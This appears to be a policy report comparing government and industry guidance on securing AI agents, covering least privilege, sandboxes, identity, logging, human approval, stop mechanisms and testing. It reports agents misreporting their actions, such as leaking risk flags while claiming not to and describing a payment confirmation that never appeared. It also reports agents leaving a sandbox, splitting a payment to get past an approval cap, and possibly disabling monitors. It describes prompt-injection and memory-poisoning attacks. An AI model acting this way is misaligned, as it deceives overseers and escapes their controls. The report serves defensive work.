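Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation for business software, applied a few of these factors when it replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Before launch, it scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

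| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a fix, which the user confirms or rejects. No engineer is involved, but a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. |
| 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix. An engineer must sign off before anything happens. |
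| 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing. Humans do the work. |

The Five Eyes agencies would probably accept most of the automated work and would certainly want agents kept away from the last group. For a company like Dayos, the two sides therefore disagree mainly about the middle 30 per cent.

Actions in the automated tier can do lasting damage, although Dayos regards them as fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reset it again but cannot retrieve any files the impostor has already copied. The tiers also depend on a distinction between an access request, which the agent handles alone, and a change to permissions, which it may not make. IMDA's account of the case does not define either term.

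The agent also judges how urgent and complex each ticket is, so a ticket it misreads could never reach the engineer. ASD and its partners say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Dayos follows this advice only in part, because people set the tiers but the agent sorts tickets into them. The company could limit the harm from a sorting mistake by blocking the agent's account from making security changes. IMDA gives no error rates for the system, so the case is better evidence that a company can run such tiers than that they are safe.

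### Least privilege, step by step

Bengio and colleagues describe least privilege as one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus, with support from bodies in Singapore, the United States and China. The manufacturer's payments agent from the previous section, which could edit supplier records and pay up to €10,000, shows what applying it would involve:

1. List what the task needs. To pay invoices, the agent must read the accounts mailbox, look up suppliers and submit payments. It has no need to edit bank details.
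2. Remove the other tools. IMDA gives the example of a coding assistant that already has the latest software documentation and so may not need web search.
3. Narrow the tools that remain. The agent could have read-only access to supplier records and a payment tool that accepts only accounts already on file. ASD and its partners warn about calendar bots that can see everyone's meetings instead of just the requesting user's.
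4. Make access expire. The agent receives a credential that lapses when the job ends, in place of a permanent password.
5. Check permission at every request. In a scenario from ASD and its partners, a customer-support system approves access once, at start-up. An attacker later compromises its scheduling component and uses the old approval to reach customer accounts, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
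6. Require explicit authorisation for any further access, and review all permissions from time to time.

With these limits, the €8,400 invoice fraud would have failed because the agent could not have changed the supplier's bank details, whatever instructions the hidden text contained. The payment tool would also need a cap per invoice to stop the agent that split a €27,000 invoice into three payments.

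Least privilege also makes agents less useful. Stability Solutions, another of IMDA's case studies, runs 26 agents with access to as much company information as possible. This lets them notice, for instance, that an engineering upgrade would disrupt a marketing campaign. The company was stricter with its first agent for outsiders, which has a separate memory and receives messages only after staff have vetted them. However, the internal agents choose what goes into that memory, so protecting company secrets depends partly on their judgement.

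### Permissions that change with the task

Companies traditionally give each role fixed permissions. An accountant can open the ledger every day, whether or not the day's work requires it. Díaz and colleagues at Google proposed that an agent's permissions should instead change with its task and what its user wants at the time. The software developer Simon Willison quotes their example of a general-purpose agent that loses the power to delete files while it helps with creative writing, and calls the approach more sophisticated than any he had seen.

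Bengio and colleagues report that China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance recommends tight limits and periodic review, which is closer to the traditional model. ASD and its partners largely agree with Google, since they want systems to grant extra rights for a sub-task and revoke them as soon as it ends. IMDA accepts fixed permissions, changing permissions or a mixture, and notes that most current authorisation systems can handle only fixed ones.

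If an agent's permissions change with its task, something has to work out what the task is. If a model infers this from the conversation, an attacker who misleads the model may obtain the permissions for the task it wrongly inferred. Fixed permissions avoid this problem, but they have to be broad enough for everything the agent might do. A company can combine the two by setting a fixed maximum and letting software narrow the agent's access within it. A wrong inference could then leave the agent with access it doesn't need, but never with more than the maximum.

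Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, does something similar with its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets new permissions by issuing a credential that names the employee records the agent may use, sets limits for expense claims and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware holds the salaries and bank details and checks each action against the credential, while the agent receives only reference codes.

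The Five Eyes limit is hard to apply to this case. Payroll is sensitive, high-stakes work, but the agent never sees the sensitive data and cannot exceed the cap. An agency that applied the limit based on the task would rule out using the agent, while one that considered only what the agent can access might allow it.

### Sandboxes and limits outside the prompt

A sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent can run code and change files without affecting other systems. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs separate barriers around files and the network. Without the network barrier, a compromised agent can send out whatever it reads, and without the file barrier, it can alter system files and may use them to escape the sandbox. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has no network access by default and can edit files only in its current workspace.

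Sandboxes can also reduce how often an agent has to ask for permission. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, let its programmers use sandboxes built into their operating systems so that coding agents could run some commands without constant approval. But agents can sometimes get out of a sandbox. ASD reported in July that OpenAI's models had left a test environment partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, although OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. A sandbox also doesn't restrict connections that a company leaves open on purpose, so an agent that is allowed to send email can still send the wrong one.

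IMDA prefers limits enforced by the system to limits written into a prompt. A prompt injection may override a line such as "never delete files" in the system prompt, or the model may lose track of it during a long task. If the agent's account has no permission to delete files, any attempt to delete them fails. IMDA also notes that users tend to write prompts inconsistently, whereas a company can apply one system rule to everyone. ASD and its partners add that agents may bypass their instructions in order to achieve a goal.

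The same reasoning applies to procedures. If an agent must always check an invoice against a purchase order before paying, IMDA would build that sequence into the software.

Fixed rules can leave gaps. A company may block an agent's file-deletion tool but forget that the agent can delete the same file from a command line. Some harms take too many forms for a fixed rule to cover. IMDA gives harmful content as an example and recommends using a model to detect it. IMDA also advises adding monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

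Deployers control less of the system around agents supplied by vendors. The pharmaceutical company MSD restricts agents built into purchased software to the vendor's own platform by default. The vendor will have tested its agent there, but perhaps not on actions that cross into other systems.

### Identity and acting on behalf of a user

A company can enforce different permissions for different agents only if its systems can tell the agents apart. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A central register should list every identity and its permissions. ASD and its partners recommend denying access to any agent missing from the register.

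The simplest way to give an agent access is to let it use its owner's login, but then a bank or mail server cannot tell the agent from the person. Bengio and colleagues report that the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, recommends "on-behalf-of" delegation instead. The agent proves who it is and what it may do for a particular user, and remains identifiable as an agent. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

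In a scenario from ASD and its partners, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. An employee from outside the IT team asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. If the system also checked the employee's permissions, it would refuse to delete them.

Delegation becomes harder when an agent serves several users with different permissions or creates its own sub-agents. IMDA says authority should generally be non-transferable. ASD and its partners are more open to an agent passing authority on, provided the grant has an expiry time and the system records the whole chain. Some sub-agents exist too briefly for permanent credentials to be practical. Other agents keep running after the user who authorised them has logged off, and Bengio and colleagues say organisations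 need a policy on whether these agents' credentials expire, pass to someone else or require fresh approval.

Developers have started to build some of the tools needed to identify agents. Google Cloud ties an agent's identity to the environment in which it runs, so a thief cannot use the agent's credential elsewhere. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that a site can confirm where they came from. The Cyberspace Administration of China has proposed a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. NIST has also begun work on related standards.

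### What to log and who may read it

Bengio and colleagues want an agent's log to contain its inputs, each tool call with its parameters and result, and traces of its reasoning, including plans it rejected. ASD and its partners also want logs to include changes to identities and privileges, and all exchanges between agents. In the case of the fraudulent invoice, the payment record alone would show an authorised agent paying €8,400 to the account on file. An investigator would also need the text of the email, the change to the supplier's record and the order of events.

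The agencies differ on how much to log. ASD and its partners want operators to monitor all of an agent's operations, including its internal processes, even though this produces large logs. IMDA tells deployers to decide what the logs are for and to prioritize risky activities such as payments. It also warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain what it did. Investigators should therefore trust the record of tool calls more than the agent's stated reasons.

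Security staff need the full technical log. Shavit and colleagues suggested giving users a simpler "action ledger", which lets them check what an agent did without having to approve every step.

Access to the full log needs limits because logs can contain sensitive inputs and tool parameters. Bengio and colleagues, citing Google's paper, note that this can make logs a target for attackers. A customer-service agent's log might combine addresses, account numbers and complaints that the company otherwise stores in separate systems. An employee without access to any of those systems might still be able to read the log. IMDA also wants companies to prevent anyone from deleting records of an agent's failures, which would make a password carelessly logged in those records permanent. Terminal 3's design reduces the danger because an agent that receives only reference codes cannot write bank details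 into a log.

### The advice on OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the open-source agent platform, breaks several of these principles by default. According to IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), it inherits all the privileges of the account that installs it, and it may obey anybody in a connected Slack channel. It keeps its logs in a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, including over 100 high-severity and more than 10 critical ones. Users can extend the agent with "skills", files of instructions and code often downloaded from a public marketplace. Security researchers found 341 malicious skills there on 1 February and 824 by 16 February.

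Chinese bodies responded first. The industry ministry's vulnerability database, the NVDB, issued "six dos and six don'ts" on 11 March, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026), and Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026) has the full text. The national emergency response centre and an industry association issued guidelines for users, companies, cloud providers and developers on 22 March, according to Cui's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (2026). Singapore's advice came in May, when IMDA published its case study. The Cyber Security Agency (CSA) drew on that study to write separate lists of advice for individuals and organisations in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026).

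| Principle | Chinese bodies | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Conditions for office work, software operations, personal assistance and financial trading | No mission-critical systems or sensitive data; individuals should avoid financial transactions |
| Least privilege | No administrator account; access only to necessary folders | No administrator account; several narrow agents in place of one powerful one |
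| Isolation | A dedicated device, virtual machine or container | A dedicated device or separate cloud instance; a basic container may not be enough |
| Credentials | Encrypted storage of keys | Separate accounts for the agent, with short-lived credentials it never sees |
| Logs | Never disable detailed audit logs | Make every action attributable and save logs in a permanent folder |

The advice differs most on financial transactions. The NVDB treats automated trading as a typical use and asks for network isolation, human review and an emergency mechanism to halt runaway orders. IMDA tells individuals to avoid using the open-source version for financial transactions. Chinese authorities were stricter about industrial and government use. Huanqiu carried a warning that industrial firms should in principle never give OpenClaw system-level permissions, because it could issue faulty commands to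 production equipment. The central government also warned state enterprises and agencies against installing it on office computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, which cites Bloomberg.

On OpenClaw, Singapore comes close to the Five Eyes position. They still differ on critical environments, where IMDA would allow agents that had built-in identity management, policy enforcement and data controls, while the Five Eyes agencies do not think the technology is ready. CSA does not vouch for the alternatives to OpenClaw, such as Nvidia's NemoClaw, and tells organisations to check for themselves whether these meet their security requirements.

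IMDA's advice on credentials is more detailed than anything in its general framework. The agent sends a request containing a placeholder, and a proxy that handles outgoing traffic replaces the placeholder with a real credential from a secure vault. An attacker who takes over the agent therefore cannot steal the credential, but can still misuse the connection while it is open. IMDA also wants the off switch, network rules and logging to run on a separate layer that the agent cannot change.

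Some of the advice is difficult to follow. The NVDB tells users not to read untrusted documents, and IMDA says to let OpenClaw retrieve data only from trusted sources, but an assistant that handles email cannot comply because anyone can write to it. IMDA describes an attack that plants two instructions separately. The first is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and the second is to export any such collection to an external backup. Each looks reasonable, and the agent stores both in memory until a later report triggers them. A filter that examined messages one at a time could miss the attack, but the proxy could still block the export if the backup's address was not on its approved list.

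## When a human must approve, supervise or stop an agent

Permissions limit what an agent can do, and human overseers decide which of the permitted actions go ahead. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every workflow when an organisation runs many agents. The organisation therefore has to decide which actions a person should review beforehand, which ones people can monitor or audit instead, and how to stop the agent if it goes wrong.

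### The four levels applied to one agent

IMDA's four levels of human involvement range from approving every action to auditing afterwards. The table applies them to the manufacturer's payments agent from the earlier sections.

| Level | What the staff do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | A clerk approves every action, including each change to a record | The clerk stops reading the requests |
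| Agent and human collaborate | The agent matches invoices to orders, and the clerk approves each payment and can take over at any time | A wrong match looks right by the time the clerk sees it |
| Agent operates, human approves | The clerk approves only payments above €10,000 | The fraudulent €8,400 invoice goes through |
| Agent operates, human observes | An accountant audits the week's payments | The money is gone before anybody looks |

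A company can set different levels of oversight for different things an agent does. ASD and its partners recommend mandatory approval for decision-making steps, live monitoring with the power to interrupt, and, after the task, audits and the ability to reverse the agent's actions. The payments agent could read email unsupervised, wait for approval before paying, and have its work audited weekly.

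The reviewer also needs options that suit the decision. IMDA considers a simple yes or no enough for a request to open a database, but suggests letting people edit an agent's plan and requiring a written justification for high-risk decisions. Amazon's Bedrock Agents service has a "return of control" option that hands the step to a person, who can change its details or add missing context. Without such an option, a clerk who notices that a payment is for the wrong amount can only approve it as it is or block it, leaving the supplier unpaid.

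### Which actions need approval

IMDA gives four triggers for approval:

- High-stakes actions include editing sensitive data, making final decisions in healthcare or law, and anything that may create legal liability.
- Irreversible actions include permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments.
- Atypical behaviour includes opening a database outside the agent's usual work, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
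- User-defined limits reflect a user's own appetite for risk, such as requiring approval for purchases above a set amount.

A company can list an agent's high-stakes and irreversible actions before launch, but to detect atypical ones it needs a record of normal behaviour, which a new agent doesn't have. The irreversible category, if applied literally, would also cover every message a customer-service agent sends. If a person had to approve each one, the agent would only be drafting messages. IMDA offers the triggers as examples, so a company can narrow them, but it must then decide which messages matter enough to need approval.

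Other frameworks put the emphasis elsewhere.

| Framework | Before the agent acts | While it acts or afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Approval under the four triggers | Automated alerts and audits of the reviewers |
| Five Eyes agencies | Approval for high-impact actions and where errors are costly, such as system resets, outgoing network connections and deletion of critical records | Live monitoring, interruption, audit and reversal |
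| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No general list of actions | People can override or reverse outputs and stop the system |
| Chinese bodies | Human review for some uses, such as automated trading with OpenClaw | "Circuit breakers", "one-click control" and alerts about critical operations |
| OpenAI's Operator | Confirmation of actions with real-world consequences, and refusal of some high-risk tasks | Active supervision on sensitive sites |

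ASD and its partners single out requests to delete logs, which the system should hold until a human has reviewed them. They leave decisions about approval to designers or operators, while IMDA would also let users set their own limits.

The two positions are compatible if users can only add approvals. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, goes further and lets users or their organisations relax the default approvals in its coding agent, CodeBuddy, for low-risk projects such as internal documentation.

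Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Apart from a two-person check on certain biometric identifications, the article doesn't list actions that need prior approval. Two companies could therefore require approval for very different actions and both comply.

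TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, calls for circuit breakers and one-click control in highly autonomous operations. Developers in China's AI industry alliance have promised to show users the full chain of an agent's actions and alert them to critical ones. An alert lets a user object, but unlike an approval request, it doesn't make the agent wait.

OpenAI's system card for Operator, an early agent that used a web browser, describes three tiers of control. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to supervise actively on sensitive sites such as email ("watch mode"), and refused some high-risk operations. Watch mode suits tasks in which reading itself is risky, because an agent can pick up a hidden instruction from an email before it has proposed anything to approve. Refusal helps when the user's approval is unreliable, for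 example because a fraudster has persuaded them to agree, but it also blocks people with a good reason for the task.

Companies must also decide how long an approval lasts. In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, while permission to run a particular command can be permanent within a project. Permanent approval prevents many interruptions, but a later command may resemble the approved one and also do something else. In IMDA's example, a programmer has approved a command that downloads documentation, and CodeBuddy can ask for approval again if a similar command also writes an unexpected file.

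### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue occurs when people receive so many requests that they approve them without scrutiny. Automation bias is excessive trust in an automated system, and it can affect someone who reviews only one request a day. Sending fewer requests reduces approval fatigue but may do little about automation bias, which tends to grow as the agent performs well.

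In responses to a consultation on agent security that NIST announced in the Federal Register (2026), several companies warned that users may approve an agent's actions out of habit. Anthropic (2026) called this "consent fatigue" and said it can happen when an agent takes hundreds of actions in a session. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a browser agent, made the same point. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the published version of Perplexity's response, calls for research on how to involve users in security decisions without losing the benefits of automation.

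Attackers can exploit tired or trusting reviewers. Microsoft (2026) lists bypassed human review among the existing failures that agents make worse. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect some attackers to wear reviewers down deliberately, or to show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests instead of long logs. For the fraudulent invoice, the clerk would need the supplier's name, the amount, the new account number and a note that the account had changed that morning. IMDA also suggests including the risk of the action or a confidence score. A confidence score could mislead the clerk, since an agent that obeys a hidden instruction may report high confidence, which gives the clerk a reason to look less closely.

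An accurate explanation can still leave out what a reviewer needs to know. CodeBuddy describes complicated commands in plain language. One of IMDA's examples is a command that makes a compressed copy of a whole database, with an explanation that the original will not change. A reviewer worried about confidentiality would also want to know who can open the folder that holds the copy.

Reviewers need training and relevant expertise too. IMDA notes that people who build software by describing it to an agent may be unable to judge the code it writes. X0PA, a recruitment software company, keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection, and trains recruiters to recognise cases its agents handle badly, such as unusual career paths. This training should help recruiters question the agents' scores, but a recruiter who reads only the top of the list will still miss a good candidate ranked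 near the bottom.

### What override rates and response times can show

IMDA advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. It says a low override rate "may signal" rubber-stamping. But the rate can also be low because the agent makes few mistakes.

Suppose two agents each send 1,000 requests. The first makes 10 errors, and its reviewer catches them all. The second makes 100 errors, and its reviewer catches 10. Both reviewers have an override rate of 1 per cent, but the second has let 90 errors through.

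To distinguish these cases, a company needs a separate estimate of how many requests were wrong. It could have a second person recheck a random sample of approvals, or insert harmless test requests with known faults and count how many the reviewer rejects. A high override rate is also ambiguous, because the agent may be performing poorly or the reviewer may be rejecting sound actions.

Comparing reviewers with each other is more informative. IMDA suggests looking for people whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. If one clerk rejects 4 per cent of requests and a colleague doing the same kind of work rejects none, a manager can investigate that difference.

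Response times are most useful for detecting hasty approvals. A reviewer who takes two seconds to approve a request that takes 20 seconds to read has probably not read it. A five-minute response is weak evidence of careful review, because the reviewer may have been doing something else.

### How much time review takes

If an agent takes 400 actions a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the review takes 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. Reviewing only the riskiest 5 per cent, or 20 actions, takes 10 minutes, but the reviewer cannot catch a harmful action that the selection rule leaves out.

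The share of harmful actions caught is the share that the rule selects for review multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer notices. In an invented example, a tired reviewer who sees all 400 actions notices half of the harmful ones, while a fresh reviewer who sees only 20 notices 90 per cent. Selective review then catches more if the rule selects at least 56 per cent of the harmful actions (0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.56). If the rule selects only 30 per cent of them, selective review catches 27 per cent, compared with the tired reviewer's 50 per cent. A company would have to measure its own rates.

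A sensible-looking rule that flags payments above €10,000 would miss both of the manufacturer's failures, the fraudulent €8,400 invoice and the €27,000 invoice that the agent split into three. A rule that flags any payment to a recently changed account would catch the fraud, and one based on the total paid per invoice would catch the split invoice.

The company could also check a random 5 per cent of the 380 actions that the rule didn't select. Checking these 19 actions would add about nine and a half minutes, keeping the total under 20 minutes a day. A small daily sample will miss most rare errors, but over several months it can reveal a kind of mistake that the rule doesn't cover.

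### Fixed checkpoints, escalation or earned autonomy

Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, reviewed more than 80 substantive responses to NIST for the Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank. They report that companies including ServiceNow, Intuit and Okta wanted human oversight to increase with an agent's autonomy and the stakes. Docusign, the electronic signature company, gave the example of a $1 million renewal going through without a checkpoint. The companies agree on this principle, but there are three main approaches to applying it.

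#### Approval at fixed points

A fixed checkpoint makes the agent wait for human approval before any listed action, regardless of how the agent assesses the risk. Engineers can test the rule before launch, and auditors can check whether it worked. Li and colleagues rank human confirmation and lists of permitted tools among the most mature defences in use, ahead of attempts to detect malicious text or train models to resist it.

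Checkpoints can slow an agent so much that it is no longer useful. Anthropic argues that if every action needs approval, the person might as well do the task themselves. A list of actions that need approval can also leave out unforeseen ways to get the same result. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent without access to email passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation, which a checkpoint on sending email would not prevent.

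Supporters of checkpoints can reply that only a few are needed, in places that many routes pass through. ASD and its partners include one such place, outgoing network connections, which data may pass through whether it leaves in an email, a web form or a calendar entry. But the data could still leave through a calendar connection that the company has already approved.

Users can also reduce interruptions by approving a plan once. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a "Plan Mode" in which it reads the code, asks questions and presents a plan before it changes any file. Anthropic concedes that this works only when plans are short enough to read. Plan review also comes too early to catch some attacks. If the payments agent presents its plan before opening the day's invoices, reviewing the plan can't expose an instruction hidden in one of them.

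#### Escalating only uncertain or risky cases

Microsoft told NIST that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers. Li and colleagues propose that users set an acceptable level of risk and that the agent ask for confirmation only for actions that exceed it. Between requests, users would receive periodic summaries of the agent's actions. Anthropic trains its Claude models to ask when they are unsure what a user wants, and says the models ask more often on harder tasks.

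An agent can be wrong without being uncertain. If it accepts a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank details, it may notice nothing unusual. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always stop at the right moments, and that whether an action is serious often depends on circumstances the model cannot see. Li and colleagues also suggest that agents could learn when to ask from users' past approvals. But if those users were already approving requests without reading them, the agent would learn to ask even less.

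Both companies want checks beyond the agent's own judgement. Anthropic would keep human approval of individual actions where it is still useful. Li and colleagues want at least one layer of ordinary software that blocks prohibited actions or limits how often they happen, whatever the model decides.

This brings them closer to ASD and its partners, who also want agents to stop and consult a human when a situation is uncertain. But the agencies object to letting an agent decide when approval is required. A company can address both concerns by allowing the agent to request extra approvals but never to waive a required one.

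#### Relaxing approval as the agent proves reliable

Under graduated autonomy, an agent starts with close supervision and needs fewer approvals as it proves reliable. ASD and its partners favour this approach and recommend continuous evaluation to decide when to increase or reduce an agent's autonomy. Developers sometimes release products in a similar way. Anthropic first gave its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, to about 1,000 subscribers and used what it learned to build safeguards before offering the agent to all paying users.

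An agent that completes 300 supervised actions without an error could still have a true error rate of about 1 per cent, because an agent with that rate would complete 300 independent actions without an error about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At 400 actions a day, a 1 per cent error rate would mean about four errors a day. To rule out an error rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the company would need about 30,000 error-free actions, or 75 days of work.

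Even this assumes that future work will resemble past work. A company learns little from months of honest invoices about how an agent will handle a fraudulent one, and a model update may suddenly change the agent's behaviour. Reviewers also come to trust the agent during those months, so they may check its work less carefully just as the company removes other checks.

Giving an agent more autonomy in stages is easier to defend if each stage relaxes supervision for only one kind of action and the company can reverse it. The manufacturer might stop reviewing small payments to long-standing accounts but still review every change of bank details, however good the agent's record. IMDA recommends defining which changes to an agent should trigger a fresh review. The manufacturer could then return the agent to closer supervision after adding a new model or tool, until the agent has built up a new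 record.

The three approaches can work together, with fixed checkpoints for a few serious actions, escalation for cases that no rule covers, and gradually looser oversight of routine work. Anthropic would put more effort into making agents easy to understand and interrupt than into more detailed permission requests, partly because experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. Oversight then depends more on being able to stop an agent in time.

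### Pausing and stopping an agent

An off switch alone gives people too little control over an agent in the middle of a long task. Claude Code lets users redirect the agent while it works, so they can correct it without abandoning the task. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework proposes a "containment ladder", in which the operator first slows the agent's use of tools, then cuts off its access to sensitive resources, and in critical cases shuts it down permanently. If a payments agent suddenly sends ten times its usual number of payments, it might be best to pause it while somebody checks, since the cause could be an attack or routine end-of-month payments.

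The stop mechanism should be outside the agent's control because a typed command to stop is only more text for the model to interpret. The model may not read the command until a long operation finishes, or may ignore it because of an injected instruction. An agent with administrator rights might also disable the program that monitors it, either because an attacker instructed it to or because the program obstructs its task.

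OpenAI's researchers argued in 2023 that an agent should be unable to halt or tamper with a user's attempt to shut it down. Huawei applies a similar rule in its HarmonyOS operating system, where agents may not disable the "back" key or the function that ends a process. An external mechanism can cancel the agent's credentials, close its network connections and end its process without relying on the model.

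Ending the main process may not stop everything an agent has started. Li and colleagues note that OpenClaw saves scheduled tasks, and agents on other platforms may have started sub-agents or background jobs. An operator needs a list of these to stop them all. A company should therefore test its stop mechanism on an agent with several jobs running, since a test on an idle agent would show very little about whether those jobs stop.

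An abrupt stop can also cause errors. Suppose somebody halts the payments agent after the bank accepts a payment but before the agent marks the invoice as paid. When the agent restarts, it may pay the invoice again. Li and colleagues warn that recovery mechanisms can repeat actions or rely on out-of-date information. Before restarting, the agent or its operator should compare the company's records with the bank's.

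### Undoing what an agent has done

ASD and its partners recommend having a way to return an agent to "known-good" behaviour when it becomes unpredictable. Restoring an earlier version might remove a faulty update or a false memory, but it would not reverse actions the agent had already taken, such as paying an invoice or deleting a customer record.

Google Cloud has proposed "agent undo stacks", which group related actions so that an operator can reverse them together. If an agent changes a supplier's address, bank details and payment terms in one task, undoing only the bank details would leave the record partly wrong. The system must save the earlier values before the agent changes anything, and when undoing changes it must not erase corrections that staff have made since.

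Undo works best within systems the company controls. It can restore an old version of a file, but it can't make a recipient forget an email, and a bank may be unable to recover money that a fraudster has already moved. A delay can substitute for undo in such cases. If the manufacturer held every payment to a changed account for 24 hours, the clerk could cancel it during that time. The supplier would get its money a day late, which most suppliers would probably accept.

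### When no reviewer can be reached

IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable, or when an agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers. If the system instead automatically approved requests left unanswered for an hour, an attacker could flood the reviewer with requests and wait for approval.

A refusal has to block other ways of reaching the same outcome as well as the individual request. Blocking a single €27,000 invoice payment while the approver was on leave did not help, because the agent could still make three smaller ones. The system should have suspended all payments on that invoice and sent the request to a deputy.

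Waiting for approval can also do damage. An agent that guards a computer network might find an intruder at three in the morning and need approval to disconnect a server. Doing nothing could let the intruder reach more machines, but disconnecting the wrong server could cut off access to a hospital's records. ASD and its partners recommend "graceful degradation", in which a system keeps some functions running when others fail. The network agent's operators could decide in advance that it may block the suspicious connection for 30 minutes and keep calling people on a contact list, but may not shut down the server. They would have to choose the temporary measure separately for each system, because even a short interruption could be dangerous in some.

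## What testing is expected before and after release

Permissions, approval rules and stop mechanisms can fail in ways their designers did not foresee, so the main frameworks call for organisations to test agents before and after release. The frameworks largely agree on what to test but differ on who should do it and how often, and none sets a score that an agent must reach.

### What to test

IMDA recommends that companies check whether an agent completes its task accurately, follows company procedures, asks for approval when it should, and calls the right tools with the right inputs in the right order. They should also check how it handles errors and unusual cases, test its security, and test several agents working together.

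GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework is more technical. It links each risk to a set of controls, some of which are tests (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025, *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, focuses on attacks in its 2025 *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide*. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework covers all kinds of AI systems.

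The table applies the six kinds of test to the manufacturer's payments agent from the earlier sections.

| What to test | Example for the payments agent | Documents that ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Does it pay 50 ordinary invoices correctly? | IMDA, Khoo and colleagues, NIST, EU AI Act |
| Obedience to policy | Does it wait for a phone check when bank details change? | IMDA, ASD and partners |
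| Tool use | Does it look up the purchase order before it pays? | IMDA, ASD and partners |
| Robustness | Does it pay twice if the bank's system times out? | All except the red-teaming guide, which covers it only in part |
| Resistance to attack | Does it obey white text hidden in an invoice? | All |
| Several agents together | Does the paying agent accept a false account number from a compromised mail-reading agent? | IMDA, ASD and partners, Cloud Security Alliance |

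Guidance on testing several agents working together is the least settled. ASD and its partners suggest "chaos testing", in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest responds. IMDA wants companies to check whether agents compete with each other and how one compromised agent affects the others. GovTech's framework relies more on monitoring for cascading failures once the agents are running.

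Khoo and colleagues rank GovTech's controls by how essential they are. Organisations must adopt the top tier, which includes comparing several models for safety and performance before deployment, trying out unfamiliar MCP servers in a sandbox, and running stress tests and simulated attacks relevant to the agent's field. They may adapt the second tier, which includes regular tests of how an agent plans when something goes wrong. But each control is tied to a particular risk, and a risk needs controls only if it scores above a threshold the organisation chooses. A company that rated unsafe plans as unlikely could arguably skip the stress tests, even though they are in the mandatory tier.

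### Checking every step of a run

An agent can complete a task correctly but break a rule while doing so. Baek, Noh and colleagues tested for this at the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). They gave 12 office and customer-service tasks to agents built on three models. The tests involved no attacks, but every task included information that the agent was supposed to withhold from someone.

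In one task, a pushy customer asks about a delayed laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models met every criterion for completing the task but broke at least one data-handling rule each time. The third broke none but completed slightly less of the task, so a company that measured only task completion would have ranked it last.

The agents' reports of what they did were unreliable too. One agent handling a refund noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags. It then included the flags in a message to the customer and reported that it had not revealed them. Another clicked "Pay" on a flight-booking site, described a confirmation page that never appeared, and added both flights to the user's calendar. These cases support IMDA's advice to test the whole workflow and suggest comparing an agent's reports with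 the messages it sent and the tools it called.

An agent can also look safe because it fails early. For example, if it never sends an email, it cannot leak anything in one. Baek and colleagues therefore left out safety criteria that an agent never had the chance to break, and counted them separately. For one model in Korea's environment, these criteria made up 19 per cent of the total on the six Korean tasks.

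### Who should test

The documents give the job to different organisations.

| Document | Who tests | When to test again |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA | The organisation that deploys the agent, whether it builds or buys it | Continuously, with a review after defined changes |
| Khoo and colleagues | Developers, with checks by a central governance team | Regularly for planning |
| ASD and partners | Developers and vendors before release, vendors and operators afterwards | Continuously |
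| NIST's risk framework | The organisation, with help from staff who did not build the system or from outside assessors | Regularly |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Red teams | Continuously |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | After a substantial modification |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | The model developer, usually with independent evaluators | At trigger points that the developer defines, and after release |

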